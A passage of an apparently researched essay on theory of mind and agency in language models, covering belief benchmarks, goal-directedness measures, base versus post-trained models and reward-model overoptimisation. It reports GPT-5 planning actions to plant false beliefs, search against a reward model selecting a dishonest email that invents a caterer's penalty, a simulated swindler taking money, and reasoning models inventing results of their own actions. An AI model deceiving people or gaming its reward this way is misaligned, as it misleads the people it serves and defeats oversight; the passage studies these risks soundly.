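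These models are old; Llama 2, for example, dates from 2023. Llama 3 70B lost only 0.213 points a round when it reasoned step by step, and GPT-5 did adapt to its opponent in Sohail and colleagues' study. The original failure therefore shouldn't be taken to describe current models.

Part of the failure may also have come from difficulty working out the best reply to the partner's move. In one version of the test, the prompt told Llama 3 which move the partner was about to make. It still lost 0.238 points a round, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising the reward. These errors could not have come from mispredicting the partner, and Riemer and colleagues attribute them to difficulty in reasoning over a long prompt.

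The DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason at length before answering, showed the opposite gap, playing slightly better than the simple program but predicting only 63.7% of its partner's moves. It may have repeated whatever move had just won, which requires no prediction and works against a partner that never changes. Consistent with this, it lost 0.906 points a round against a partner that reacted to the previous round.

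### Households with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much harder tasks. Its 300 tasks are set in a simulated house, usually with three agents. Each agent has private information, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In half of the tasks, agents also have private aims.

In one task, the first agent knows that a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen, but it can't enter the kitchen. The second agent knows where the frame is. The first agent spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone about the cabinet. Meanwhile, the second agent guessed the frame belonged on cabinet 40 and sent a third agent to put it there. By the time the first agent named the right cabinet, it was too late to move the frame.

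An attempt succeeds if everything in the house is in the required state at the end. The agents then answer questions about one another's knowledge, such as whether a teammate thinks the fridge is open, so each task has separate scores for acting and answering. Seven models attempted each task three times. On the harder of two task sets, no model completed any task in all three attempts, although the models answered many of the questions about one another's knowledge correctly.

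The seven models averaged 45.0% on these questions, with scores ranging from 31.7% to 63.3%. Juneja and colleagues report this average correctly in one place but call it the highest score in another.

Comparing 45.0% with 0.0% exaggerates the gap, because the first figure is an average over single attempts and the second requires three successes in a row. On single attempts, the models completed 5.2% of the hard tasks on average, and a model with that success rate would rarely succeed three times in a row. The gap is still large when both scores use the same measure. It is 45.0% on the belief questions against 5.2% on the hard tasks for single attempts, and about 16% against 0.0% under the stricter rule.

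The table gives the single-attempt percentages for four of the models on both sets.

| Model | Standard set: acting | Standard set: answering | Hard set: acting | Hard set: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

On the standard set, both Gemini models did better at carrying out the tasks than at answering questions about beliefs. So did two weaker models, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2, but by margins too small to mean much. All seven models answered more belief questions correctly on the hard set than on the standard one. The hard tasks were harder to carry out, but the questions about them seem to have been easier, so the size of the gap between acting and answering depends heavily on which tasks are in the set.

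The way the tasks were made also affects the gap. An AI coding agent wrote them from examples, most of which were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed (80% for the standard set and 90% for the hard one). The pipeline then kept a new task only if a target model failed it when the information was split between agents but succeeded when every agent knew everything. This selection lowers models' scores on carrying out the tasks, whereas the belief questions were not selected for wrong answers.

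This selection is reasonable for finding weaknesses, and the second condition is valuable because a model could complete each task when every agent had all the information, so the failures are unlikely to come from an inability to open cupboards or find objects. But the scores don't measure how often models would fail at ordinary household cooperation. They also seem to cover about 40 tasks in each set instead of the full 150, since the shares of tasks solved at least once are all multiples of 2.5%.

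Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In eight, an agent did its physical job but never made sure the teammate who needed to know had found out. Some other failures look more like lapses in following the rules. In one, an agent twice tried to message a teammate it couldn't reach, and its message to the one it could reach was about something less important than the fact the team needed.

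### Creating a belief by acting

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne test, in which a model reads a story and reports a character's false belief. Here the model has to produce the false belief by moving people and objects between rooms, and it can't tell the characters anything.

One goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe a laptop is in the break room, while the laptop is in reception. The model can send Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia on to the cafeteria, then move the laptop to reception. Olivia doesn't see the last move, so she still believes the laptop is in the break room. Harder goals involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or combine up to three simpler goals.

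The 600 tasks covered 120 goals, each in five settings such as a hospital and a hotel. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story where the goal had already come about and answered a question about each part of it. The model passed only if it answered every question correctly. Forty people did the acting version using a click-and-drag display, with one human attempt per task. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

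| | Succeeded by acting | Answered every question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| People | 54.8% | not tested |

For three of the models, acting was much harder than answering. This makes sense, because moving someone to create one belief can spoil another, while each question can be answered separately. GPT-5 showed no clear difference overall, but it often succeeded on different tasks in the two versions. It achieved 74 goals by acting despite getting at least one question about them wrong, and failed to achieve 62 despite answering every question correctly, so its wrong answers were a poor guide to which goals it would fail to achieve by acting. Slater and colleagues suggest that models increasingly trained as agents may handle a problem better when it is posed as a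 task.

The human score is only a rough standard of comparison because the participants were paid online volunteers who had passed two practice tasks, and their display differed from the text the models received. People's results also varied less between settings than GPT-5's did, which may mean that GPT-5 relied more on associations with particular words.

Creating a false belief was harder than creating a true one for both people and models. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, since deception would be harder than honest help. But the difference was small for GPT-5, the strongest model. Their statistics imply that it succeeded on about 88% of the tasks with only true beliefs and 80% of those with a false one, compared with about 89% and 55% for people.

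In this task, GPT-5 behaved as a goal-directed agent, because it chose its actions for their effect on what someone would believe. The instructions supplied the goal, and the characters went wherever the model sent them. The results therefore show that GPT-5 could plan around other people's beliefs, but not whether it would try to deceive anyone without being told to.

### Coordinating without communication

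Two people who must meet in a city without arranging a place may both go to the main station, because each expects the other to think of it. A choice that stands out in this way is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test whether a model can take account of what its partner doesn't know.

Two copies of the same model have to choose the same word from a list without communicating. The prompt tells one that it is a tailor and the other that it is a surgeon. The words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and the expected choice depends on what each player knows:

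- If each player knows the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor can work that out.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", which has no connection with either.

Fourteen models played 90 games each, based on ten pairs of professions. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly all games of the first two kinds. When neither player knew the other's profession, it had trouble unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. When one player knew more, most of the other models made the expected choice only about 20% to 30% of the time. The usual mistake was for the better-informed player to choose its own profession's word or the shared one, as if its partner had the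 same information. When neither player knew, the other models almost always failed without that prompt.

Rocca and colleagues took the models' written reasoning as evidence that the models struggle to track who knows what. They also found many games in which the reasoning was correct about what both players knew, but the players still chose different words.

The design of this pilot study makes its results uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word lists, which may have helped it make the expected choices. It was compared only with a lighter Gemini model and open models of at most 31 billion parameters, not with leading models from other companies. The study also had no human comparison. Two strangers who saw those four words might not settle on "bicycle", so some of the failures may reflect a different view of which word stands out.

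### Why the two abilities come apart

A model can be good at mind-reading but bad at acting on it, or vice versa. The base version of Llama 2 predicted well but played badly, while the DeepSeek model did the reverse. GPT-5 produced some beliefs in others that it couldn't correctly report, and reported some that it couldn't produce. A low score on one ability therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the other.

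It also doesn't show that the weaker ability is missing altogether. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives three possible explanations when a model answers well but acts badly. The model may lack the ability and answer the questions some other way. It may have the ability but not apply it unless the prompt calls for it. Or it may represent the other agent's beliefs internally but not use those representations to choose its actions.

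Better prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy at choosing whom to help from 50% to 71%. This supports the second explanation, since such a gain would be unlikely if the ability were missing entirely. The third explanation is harder to test. Researchers can change a model's internal representation of a belief and see whether its answer changes, as Prakash and colleagues did. According to the textbook, the decisive experiment would make the same kind of change while a model plays a game such as Hanabi, in which players see one another's cards but not their own. If the model's moves changed, the representation would be influencing action. No one is known to have run this experiment, according to the textbook.

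A gap can also close quickly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024, achieved none of the 440 false-belief goals in Slater and colleagues' test, while GPT-5, from August 2025, achieved 350. Haiku is a small model, so time doesn't explain the whole difference, but models can also carry out much longer tasks now than they could then. Riemer and colleagues grant that reinforcement learning would easily fix the failures in their simple games.

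The base version of Llama 2 is the most useful test of the claim that modelling people requires agency, because it was trained only to predict text. It predicted its partner's moves but couldn't respond to them sensibly, so accurate prediction does not automatically bring skilled action. This result is modest, because it is easy to predict that a partner who has played rock 99 times in a row will play it again, and bad play doesn't prove that a system has no goals. Centaur's failure to switch to the better option doesn't prove that either.

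Riemer and colleagues accept that the literal ability would be enough where people want information from a system and make the decisions themselves. A guardrail that estimates whether someone would object to an action is a similar case, since a fixed rule can then block the action. The opposite gap is more worrying for safety, because testers who only ask an AI agent questions about other people's beliefs may underestimate how well it can manipulate those beliefs.

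The rock-paper-scissors results also show that a very simple program can turn a predictor into a competent player. The regret of 0.048 is what Llama 2 would have achieved if a program had taken its prediction and looked up the winning reply in a table with three entries. No such table exists for the household tasks, where the best message depends on who can enter the kitchen, who already knows about the cabinet and how many messages are left. In those tasks, either the model or the program around it has to plan.

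## A text predictor turned into an agent

Most AI agents in use today started as base models, like the version of Llama 2 that predicted its partner's moves but played no better than chance. Developers turn these models into agents in stages. Suppose the host has to move her party from seven to eight and wants a language model to make sure all twelve guests know.

### From predicted text to finished tasks

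To make a base model, developers take a large, fixed collection of text and adjust the model until it gives a high probability to each token that came next. Given the opening of the host's email, the model outputs probabilities for the next token, and sampling one token after another produces an email. It might also produce a guest's reply or an advertisement for a caterer, because real documents continue in those ways too. The training never favoured a text because of what a reader did after reading it. But someone can still act on the model's prediction directly by sending the email, just as someone can play the moves Maia predicts.

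Instruction tuning makes the model write the email when the host asks for it. Developers first train it on requests paired with good answers. The model is still predicting a fixed record, though one chosen for its usefulness. Then people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely, usually using a second network that predicts those preferences. Training now selects outputs for a small effect, a reader's opinion of a single answer, and doesn't take into account whether any guest turns up at eight.

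The next addition is a scaffold, which is code that calls the model and acts on its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this code a "harness" and defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The code sends the email, waits, adds the four replies that arrive to the model's prompt, and calls the model again. The model then writes to the other eight guests. Its parameters have not changed, so it gives the same probabilities for the same text as before. But the model and scaffold together adjust each message based on the result of the last one and continue until everyone has answered. It makes sense to call the combination goal-directed, even if nobody would call the model alone that.

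Finally, developers use reinforcement learning on whole tasks, usually with the scaffold attached. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the sequences of outputs that ended in success more likely. If success means that all twelve guests confirmed, training reinforces emails because they got replies, whether they were polite, nagging or untrue. Events in the world now change the model's parameters, so the training is no longer consequence-invariant in Bengio and colleagues' sense.

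This kind of training works best when a program can check the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, but notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. For example, a program can count confirmations but can't easily check whether the host would have liked the wording.

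### Simulated agents

Several writers have argued that a base model represents agents without being one. In the 2022 paper *Language Models as Agent Models*, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas points out that people with incompatible beliefs and aims wrote the training text, so a model of the whole collection need not share any of those beliefs. But inferring what a document's author believes and wants helps the model predict how that document continues. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes do this, roughly and incompletely, and that what they infer then shapes the text they produce. This account fits the experiments in which Steele and colleagues switched a base model between Anna's belief and the facts.

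*Simulators*, an essay from the same year by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compares a base model to the laws of physics, which determine what a hungry animal does next without being hungry themselves. Similarly, a base model can write a swindler's letter and then the detective's report on it. Its training rewards accurate prediction of both texts, regardless of which character wins.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied a related idea to chatbots in *Role play with large language models*, published in Nature in 2023. They consider a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names one. If the player regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person playing fairly would have chosen an object at the start, but the chatbot seems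 to maintain a range of possible characters who could have given those answers.

One objection is that a simulated swindler with an email account takes real money. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, and warn that a chatbot playing a character who fears for its survival could do as much harm as a person in that position. The danger seems real, but it doesn't support the agency step, which is the claim that understanding people already requires goals. The harm happens only if somebody connects the text to tools.

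The simulator view is also less convincing for later stages of training. Training a model to complete tasks reinforces whatever internal processes lead to success, whichever character the model is writing. Physics is then no longer a good comparison, because the laws of physics don't change in response to whether an animal manages to eat.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to replace arguments about such comparisons with numbers. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. They turn the goal into predictions with the formula that Baker and colleagues used for walkers in a maze, choosing the β that predicts best. The score is:

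goal-directedness = average of [ln(probability predicted from the goal) − ln(1 / number of options)]

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. If reaching the cheese counts as 1 and missing it as −1, the best β is about 0.69, which predicts an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure detects any relation to the cheese that is unlikely to be accidental.

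MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness for any outcome it cannot influence. A forecast that nobody acts on therefore isn't directed at anything, though it can be once a scaffold acts on it. The simulated swindler would score well for getting money once its emails were sent, even though the model's parameters hadn't changed. The measure describes a system in its setting, so we can't tell from it whether the goal belongs to the model, the character or the person who wrote the prompt.

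Rajcic and Søgaard add that the method assumes nothing around the agent reacts strategically. If two mice can see each other and want the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes too large as the options multiply. This seriously limits the method's use for studying assistants, since they work with people who respond to them.

A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities:

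goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task from Everitt's team, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. The team first tested how accurately each model measured a single block when that was the whole task. Suppose random choices give a 15 cm tower on average, and a model could build an 18 cm tower given its measuring skill but actually builds a 17 cm one. It then scores 0.67, because it achieved 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random choices.

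Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025. Most had goal-directedness scores below 1 on some tasks, typically because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Prompts urging them to try hard helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The researchers left out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the results of their own actions, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents.

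Both measures need someone to specify the task or the possible goals. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using empowerment, which is how much an agent's choice of action can change what it will later observe. Measuring empowerment doesn't require a list of goals, but it shows only how much influence an agent has, not what the agent is trying to do with it. Good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence of a system's aims as systems improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with other aims may behave helpfully because doing so serves them.

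### Which ability came first

GPT-4 could do very little on its own when it came out in March 2023, but Strachan and colleagues found that it did as well as people on false-belief stories and better on hints and irony. This suggests that understanding people well doesn't depend on general agency.

The evaluation organisation METR measures this with time horizons, mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, and the best models reached about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. Later that year, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,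 2026) reported that public models were still improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

The individual figures are uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons, allowing for more uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That shift is small compared with the roughly 180-fold increase from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6.

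A model can match people on short tests of intent long before it can work alone for a day. This is evidence against the claim that passing such tests requires the ability to carry out long tasks. It doesn't show that GPT-4 had no goals, because GPT-4 had already been through post-training, and a time horizon measures how competent a system is, not whether it pursues goals.

The comparison also doesn't control for task length. A person needs less than a minute to read a false-belief story and answer the question, well within GPT-4's four minutes. The order of events may therefore show only that models mastered short tasks before long ones, in psychology as in software. A better comparison would use an intent task that takes people hours, such as reading a family's letters from the past year to work out why two guests shouldn't sit together. If models without much agency did well on that task,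 it would be much stronger evidence against the agency step.

Long horizons don't yet extend to every kind of work, either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Working out what a host would have wanted may be more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

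### Does post-training make a model worse at predicting people?

The agency step also suggests that a model should get better at predicting people, or at least no worse, as it becomes more of an agent. Binz and colleagues tested something close to this with Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people and is a successor to the collection of experiments used to train Centaur. They compared base models from three families with post-trained versions of the same models by the probability each gave to what people did.

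The base model did better in almost every comparison. Instruction tuning made models worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training for reasoning by 0.14. These effects are very small, since psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. But in the Qwen family the decline from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. The declines were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning, where training for correct answers presumably removes human errors that the base model had learned to predict. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and similar details made almost no difference.

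*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a much more lopsided result in games. It tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions by people bargaining, negotiating prices, deciding whether to trust a seller, or playing repeated games. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's in 22. These counts don't show how large the differences were. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained ones.

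The result reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models won about four to one on games played only once, about two to one on choices between lotteries, and also in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls predictions towards what people ought to do, which predicts behaviour well until the players have a history with each other. A player who was cheated in round three may turn down a good offer in round four, and the post-trained models seem to underestimate this.

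Assistants are also poor at playing users. Real users reveal what they want bit by bit, in clumsy phrases, while an assistant playing a user tends to state the whole request clearly. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained Llama models on about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT to produce the user's side. In maths and coding conversations, GPT-4o's success rate was 74.6% when an assistant model played the user and 57.4% when their simulator did. A test with an unrealistically clear user therefore overestimates how well an assistant infers intent. Unrealistic simulated users can also affect training. Because the choice of simulator shapes the assistant, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants by reinforcement learning on conversations with simulated users, then tests them with real people.

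Before any training on users' messages, Naous and colleagues found that the assistant versions of Llama predicted those messages better than the base versions did, perhaps because the base models weren't used to the chat format. After both were given the same training on users' messages, the models that had started from base versions predicted them better. Naous and colleagues describe base models as neutral starting points that developers can train into either an assistant or a user.

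### A real trade-off or a side effect?

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on preferences should make a model worse at predicting what people write. The standard objective rewards answers that people like and penalises distance from the original model. Its best solution is the rule that Jacob and colleagues used for human-like search, with people's approval in place of the chance of winning. The rule multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people answer a question curtly and 40% thoroughly, and the original model predicts this exactly. If the thorough answer earns 1 more unit of reward and λ is 1, the new model answers thoroughly 64% of the time. This makes it a better assistant, but it now overestimates how often people answer thoroughly. If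 the original model matches people perfectly, any reward that favours some of their answers over others makes the match worse.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained models on answers people had written on public forums, weighting all the answers equally or giving more weight to those readers had voted for. The stronger the weighting, the worse the models predicted new human answers. Giving more weight to unpopular answers had the same effect, and so did assigning the weights at random. Uneven weighting itself therefore makes the predictions worse, even when people wrote all the text.

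In chess, though, a modest amount of the same adjustment improved the predictions. This is mathematically possible because an adjustment can help when the original model mispredicts people and the reward happens to correct the error, as search did for Maia. Yuan's team looked for a similar correction in three human preference datasets and found no consistent evidence of one.

A single set of probabilities can't match both what people say and what they would like to hear, but developers can avoid this trade-off by keeping two models, or one model with two sets of adapters. Whether extra training makes a model more or less human-like depends on what the training rewards. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, training directly on human responses made models more human-like again, more strongly and consistently than giving them personas or training them to prefer human answers to their own. Similarly,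 training Centaur on human choices improved its predictions on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations.

Base models, which have had no training in pursuing goals, usually predict human choices at least as well as the agents made from them. This is modest evidence against the agency step. However, post-trained models still score best on written questions about belief and intention, and researchers have rarely given base models the harder versions of those tests.

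### What an agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a model of its environment, meaning approximate probabilities for what each action will lead to in each situation. This doesn't support the agency step, because it shows that such agents have world models, not that a system with a world model is an agent.

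The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot has a key that opens a stiff lock 70% of the time. Someone asks it to make ten attempts and lets it choose between two goals, which are to succeed at most six times or to succeed more than six times. A competent robot chooses the second, because its chance is about 65%. If the dividing line is seven instead of six, it chooses the first. The point where it switches reveals that its behaviour depends on a success rate of around 0.7. The error in a probability recovered this way is limited by:

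error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here P is the true probability, n is the number of subgoals the agent can pursue in sequence, and δ is the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. For the lock, with δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.34 for an agent that can manage five subgoals and 0.07 for one that can manage 101. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method still worked well on agents that failed completely at some goals.

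An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices can be perfect without revealing anything about these probabilities.

The theorem shows that general competence requires knowledge, but it doesn't show that a system with that knowledge must be an agent. The proof produces a counterexample, because the list of probabilities recovered from the robot is a world model that takes no actions. Richens and colleagues mention proposals to build such systems on purpose, as "passive oracles".

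When an agent works among people, their reactions are part of its environment. The theorem suggests that such an agent must learn to predict those reactions, which would explain why skilled agents tend to be good at reading people, even if reading people doesn't require being a skilled agent. The original proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, but people's beliefs are hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption and also covers agents that act partly at random. But a world model predicts what people will do, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to inferring what they want from what they do.

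This work also gives anyone who wants to build a pure predictor a reason for caution. A planner with an accurate world model can work out good actions for any well-defined goal without further experience, so the better the predictor, the less someone would have to add to turn it into an agent.

### Why a tool might not stay a tool

A tool AI only computes answers for people to use, as a route planner does. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that developers will keep giving such systems the ability to act. Part of the argument is economic. A tool has to wait for someone to read its answer and act on it, so a company whose AI acts by itself will work faster and at lower cost.

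The other part is about intelligence. A system learns and reasons better if it can choose which examples to study, which calculations to spend more time on, and when to look something up or run an experiment. These choices are all actions, and reinforcement learning can improve them. Gwern concludes that agents will be better even at answering questions.

The economic part has held up well, as the rapid growth in time horizons since 2023 shows. The part about intelligence is less clearly true for intent modelling. An agent can ask the host whether the presents are for the guests, while a passive predictor has to guess, and asking could help more than a great deal of training. But the training that turns today's models into agents has not generally made them better at predicting human choices.

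One reply is to keep the parts separate. One component predicts, a second suggests which question would improve the prediction most, and a person or a fixed rule decides whether to ask it. The second component does choose among actions, but its score depends only on the accuracy of the forecast. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI services with bounded tasks could together provide very advanced abilities, including the development of new AI, without one agent that pursues its own goals. Small systems can keep such parts separate. Carlson left a chess predictor unchanged and used a separate engine to search. In the agents that Wilson and colleagues describe, beliefs and preferences are separate quantities, so a researcher can change one without changing the other.

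It is an open question whether a separated system can keep up with an integrated one on difficult problems, and Gwern's argument gives a reason to expect the separated system to be slower. The separation also lasts only as long as no one with access to the predictor adds a scaffold.

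## Reward models and the agents trained on them

The second network in instruction tuning, which predicts which answers people will prefer, is called a reward model. It is probably the most widely used narrow model of what people want, and developers keep it separate from the model it helps to train. It takes a request and an answer and outputs a score, but it doesn't write answers or choose actions.

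### Learning scores from comparisons

Raters find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give each one a consistent mark, so developers collect comparisons. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula turns the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Applied to the difference between two drafts' scores, it gives the predicted probability that people prefer the first draft. If two drafts of the host's email to her guests score 2 and 1, that probability is 0.73, and scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Training adjusts the network to raise the predicted probability of the choices people made. The loss is 0.31 nats if a rater picks the first draft and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. In the second case, training moves the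 two scores closer together or reverses their order.

This is the same formula that described the man outside his office, with two drafts in place of two cafés and a β of 1. In effect, training the reward model is inverse planning applied to the raters, since it finds the scores under which their choices make sense. This relies on the assumption that people choose well apart from random noise, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't justify that assumption. If raters regularly prefer flattery to accuracy, the reward model learns to score flattery highly, and the comparisons contain no evidence that this is a mistake.

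A reward model has no planner in its code. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a score, so the reward model's knowledge of the world comes from text. They then train it on a fixed set of comparisons between responses, and this training doesn't depend on how anyone later uses the scores.

### Predicting scientists' judgements

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tested how well a reward model can learn expert taste. They gave 26 language models the background and central question of recent scientific papers, but not the papers' hypotheses, and had the models propose their own. They then sent each paper's authors five of these ideas. In all, 6,749 scientists rated ideas for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them.

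Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated differently. The model gave each idea separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. The table shows how often several systems picked the idea the scientist had rated higher, where guessing would give 50%.

| System | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
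| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork, a leading general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, asked which idea is better | 61% | 59% | 61% |

Bao and colleagues report that their models beat the strongest existing ones by up to 27%, which appears to be a relative gain in accuracy. Their biology model beats Skywork by 20, 9 and 12 percentage points, or about 14 on average, which matches the average gain they report. Dividing each gain by Skywork's own accuracy gives an average of about 27%.

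The advantage depends heavily on how the general models were tested. Language models that scored ideas one at a time often gave both ideas in a pair similar middling marks, which counted against them because the test had no ties. When Bao and colleagues asked o4-mini directly which idea was better, the biology model's lead shrank to about 6 points on average. They distrust the direct answers because swapping the order of the ideas or rewording the question changed the results. The general models' figures also seem to cover all fields, while the top row covers only biology.

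Bao and colleagues also compare their models with peer reviewers, who agreed 61% of the time about which of two conference papers was better. The reviewers' task was different, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how consistent expert taste is.

A fairly small model learned something about expert judgement that larger general models had not. A version with 32 billion parameters did no better than the one with 14 billion. The reward model also received the scientist's own hypotheses, so some of its accuracy may come simply from how closely an idea resembled them. Scientists tended to rate ideas similar to their own as more feasible and more probable, but less novel.

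The reward model also learned opinions about ideas, which are only part of what a scientist wants. Bao and colleagues didn't train it to predict the fourth rating, willingness to adopt an idea. That rating depended more than twice as strongly on how likely an idea seemed to be true as on how novel it seemed.

### When a score becomes a target

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be a poor target for training an agent. Suppose one draft email in a thousand invents a reason for the guests to reply quickly, such as a caterer who will charge the host for every missing answer. The host would be horrified, but the reward model scores these drafts above all others. If it makes no other mistakes, it will correctly rank about 99.8% of randomly chosen pairs.

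If a program generates 10 drafts and sends the one with the highest score, the chance of sending a dishonest one is about 1%. With 1,000 drafts it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. The reward model is just as accurate, but a larger search is more likely to find a dishonest draft that it wrongly scores highly. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, because once a dishonest draft has scored well, training makes similar drafts more common.

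Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, which they called overoptimisation. Human comparisons on the necessary scale would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained other reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then selected or trained for high proxy scores and checked what the gold model thought of the results. Gold scores rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed this curve:

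gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new answers and the original model's answers, the same measure used to keep chess search close to human play. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates. With a million candidates it drops to about 1.0, although the selected answer's proxy score is higher.

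Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. However cleverly anyone uses the comparisons, the average improvement can't exceed this limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

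In this formula, σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. In the simplest case, where p is 1, the maximum gain is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum by only 37%. With 600 comparisons, moving more than about 7 nats from the original model doesn't raise the maximum gain.

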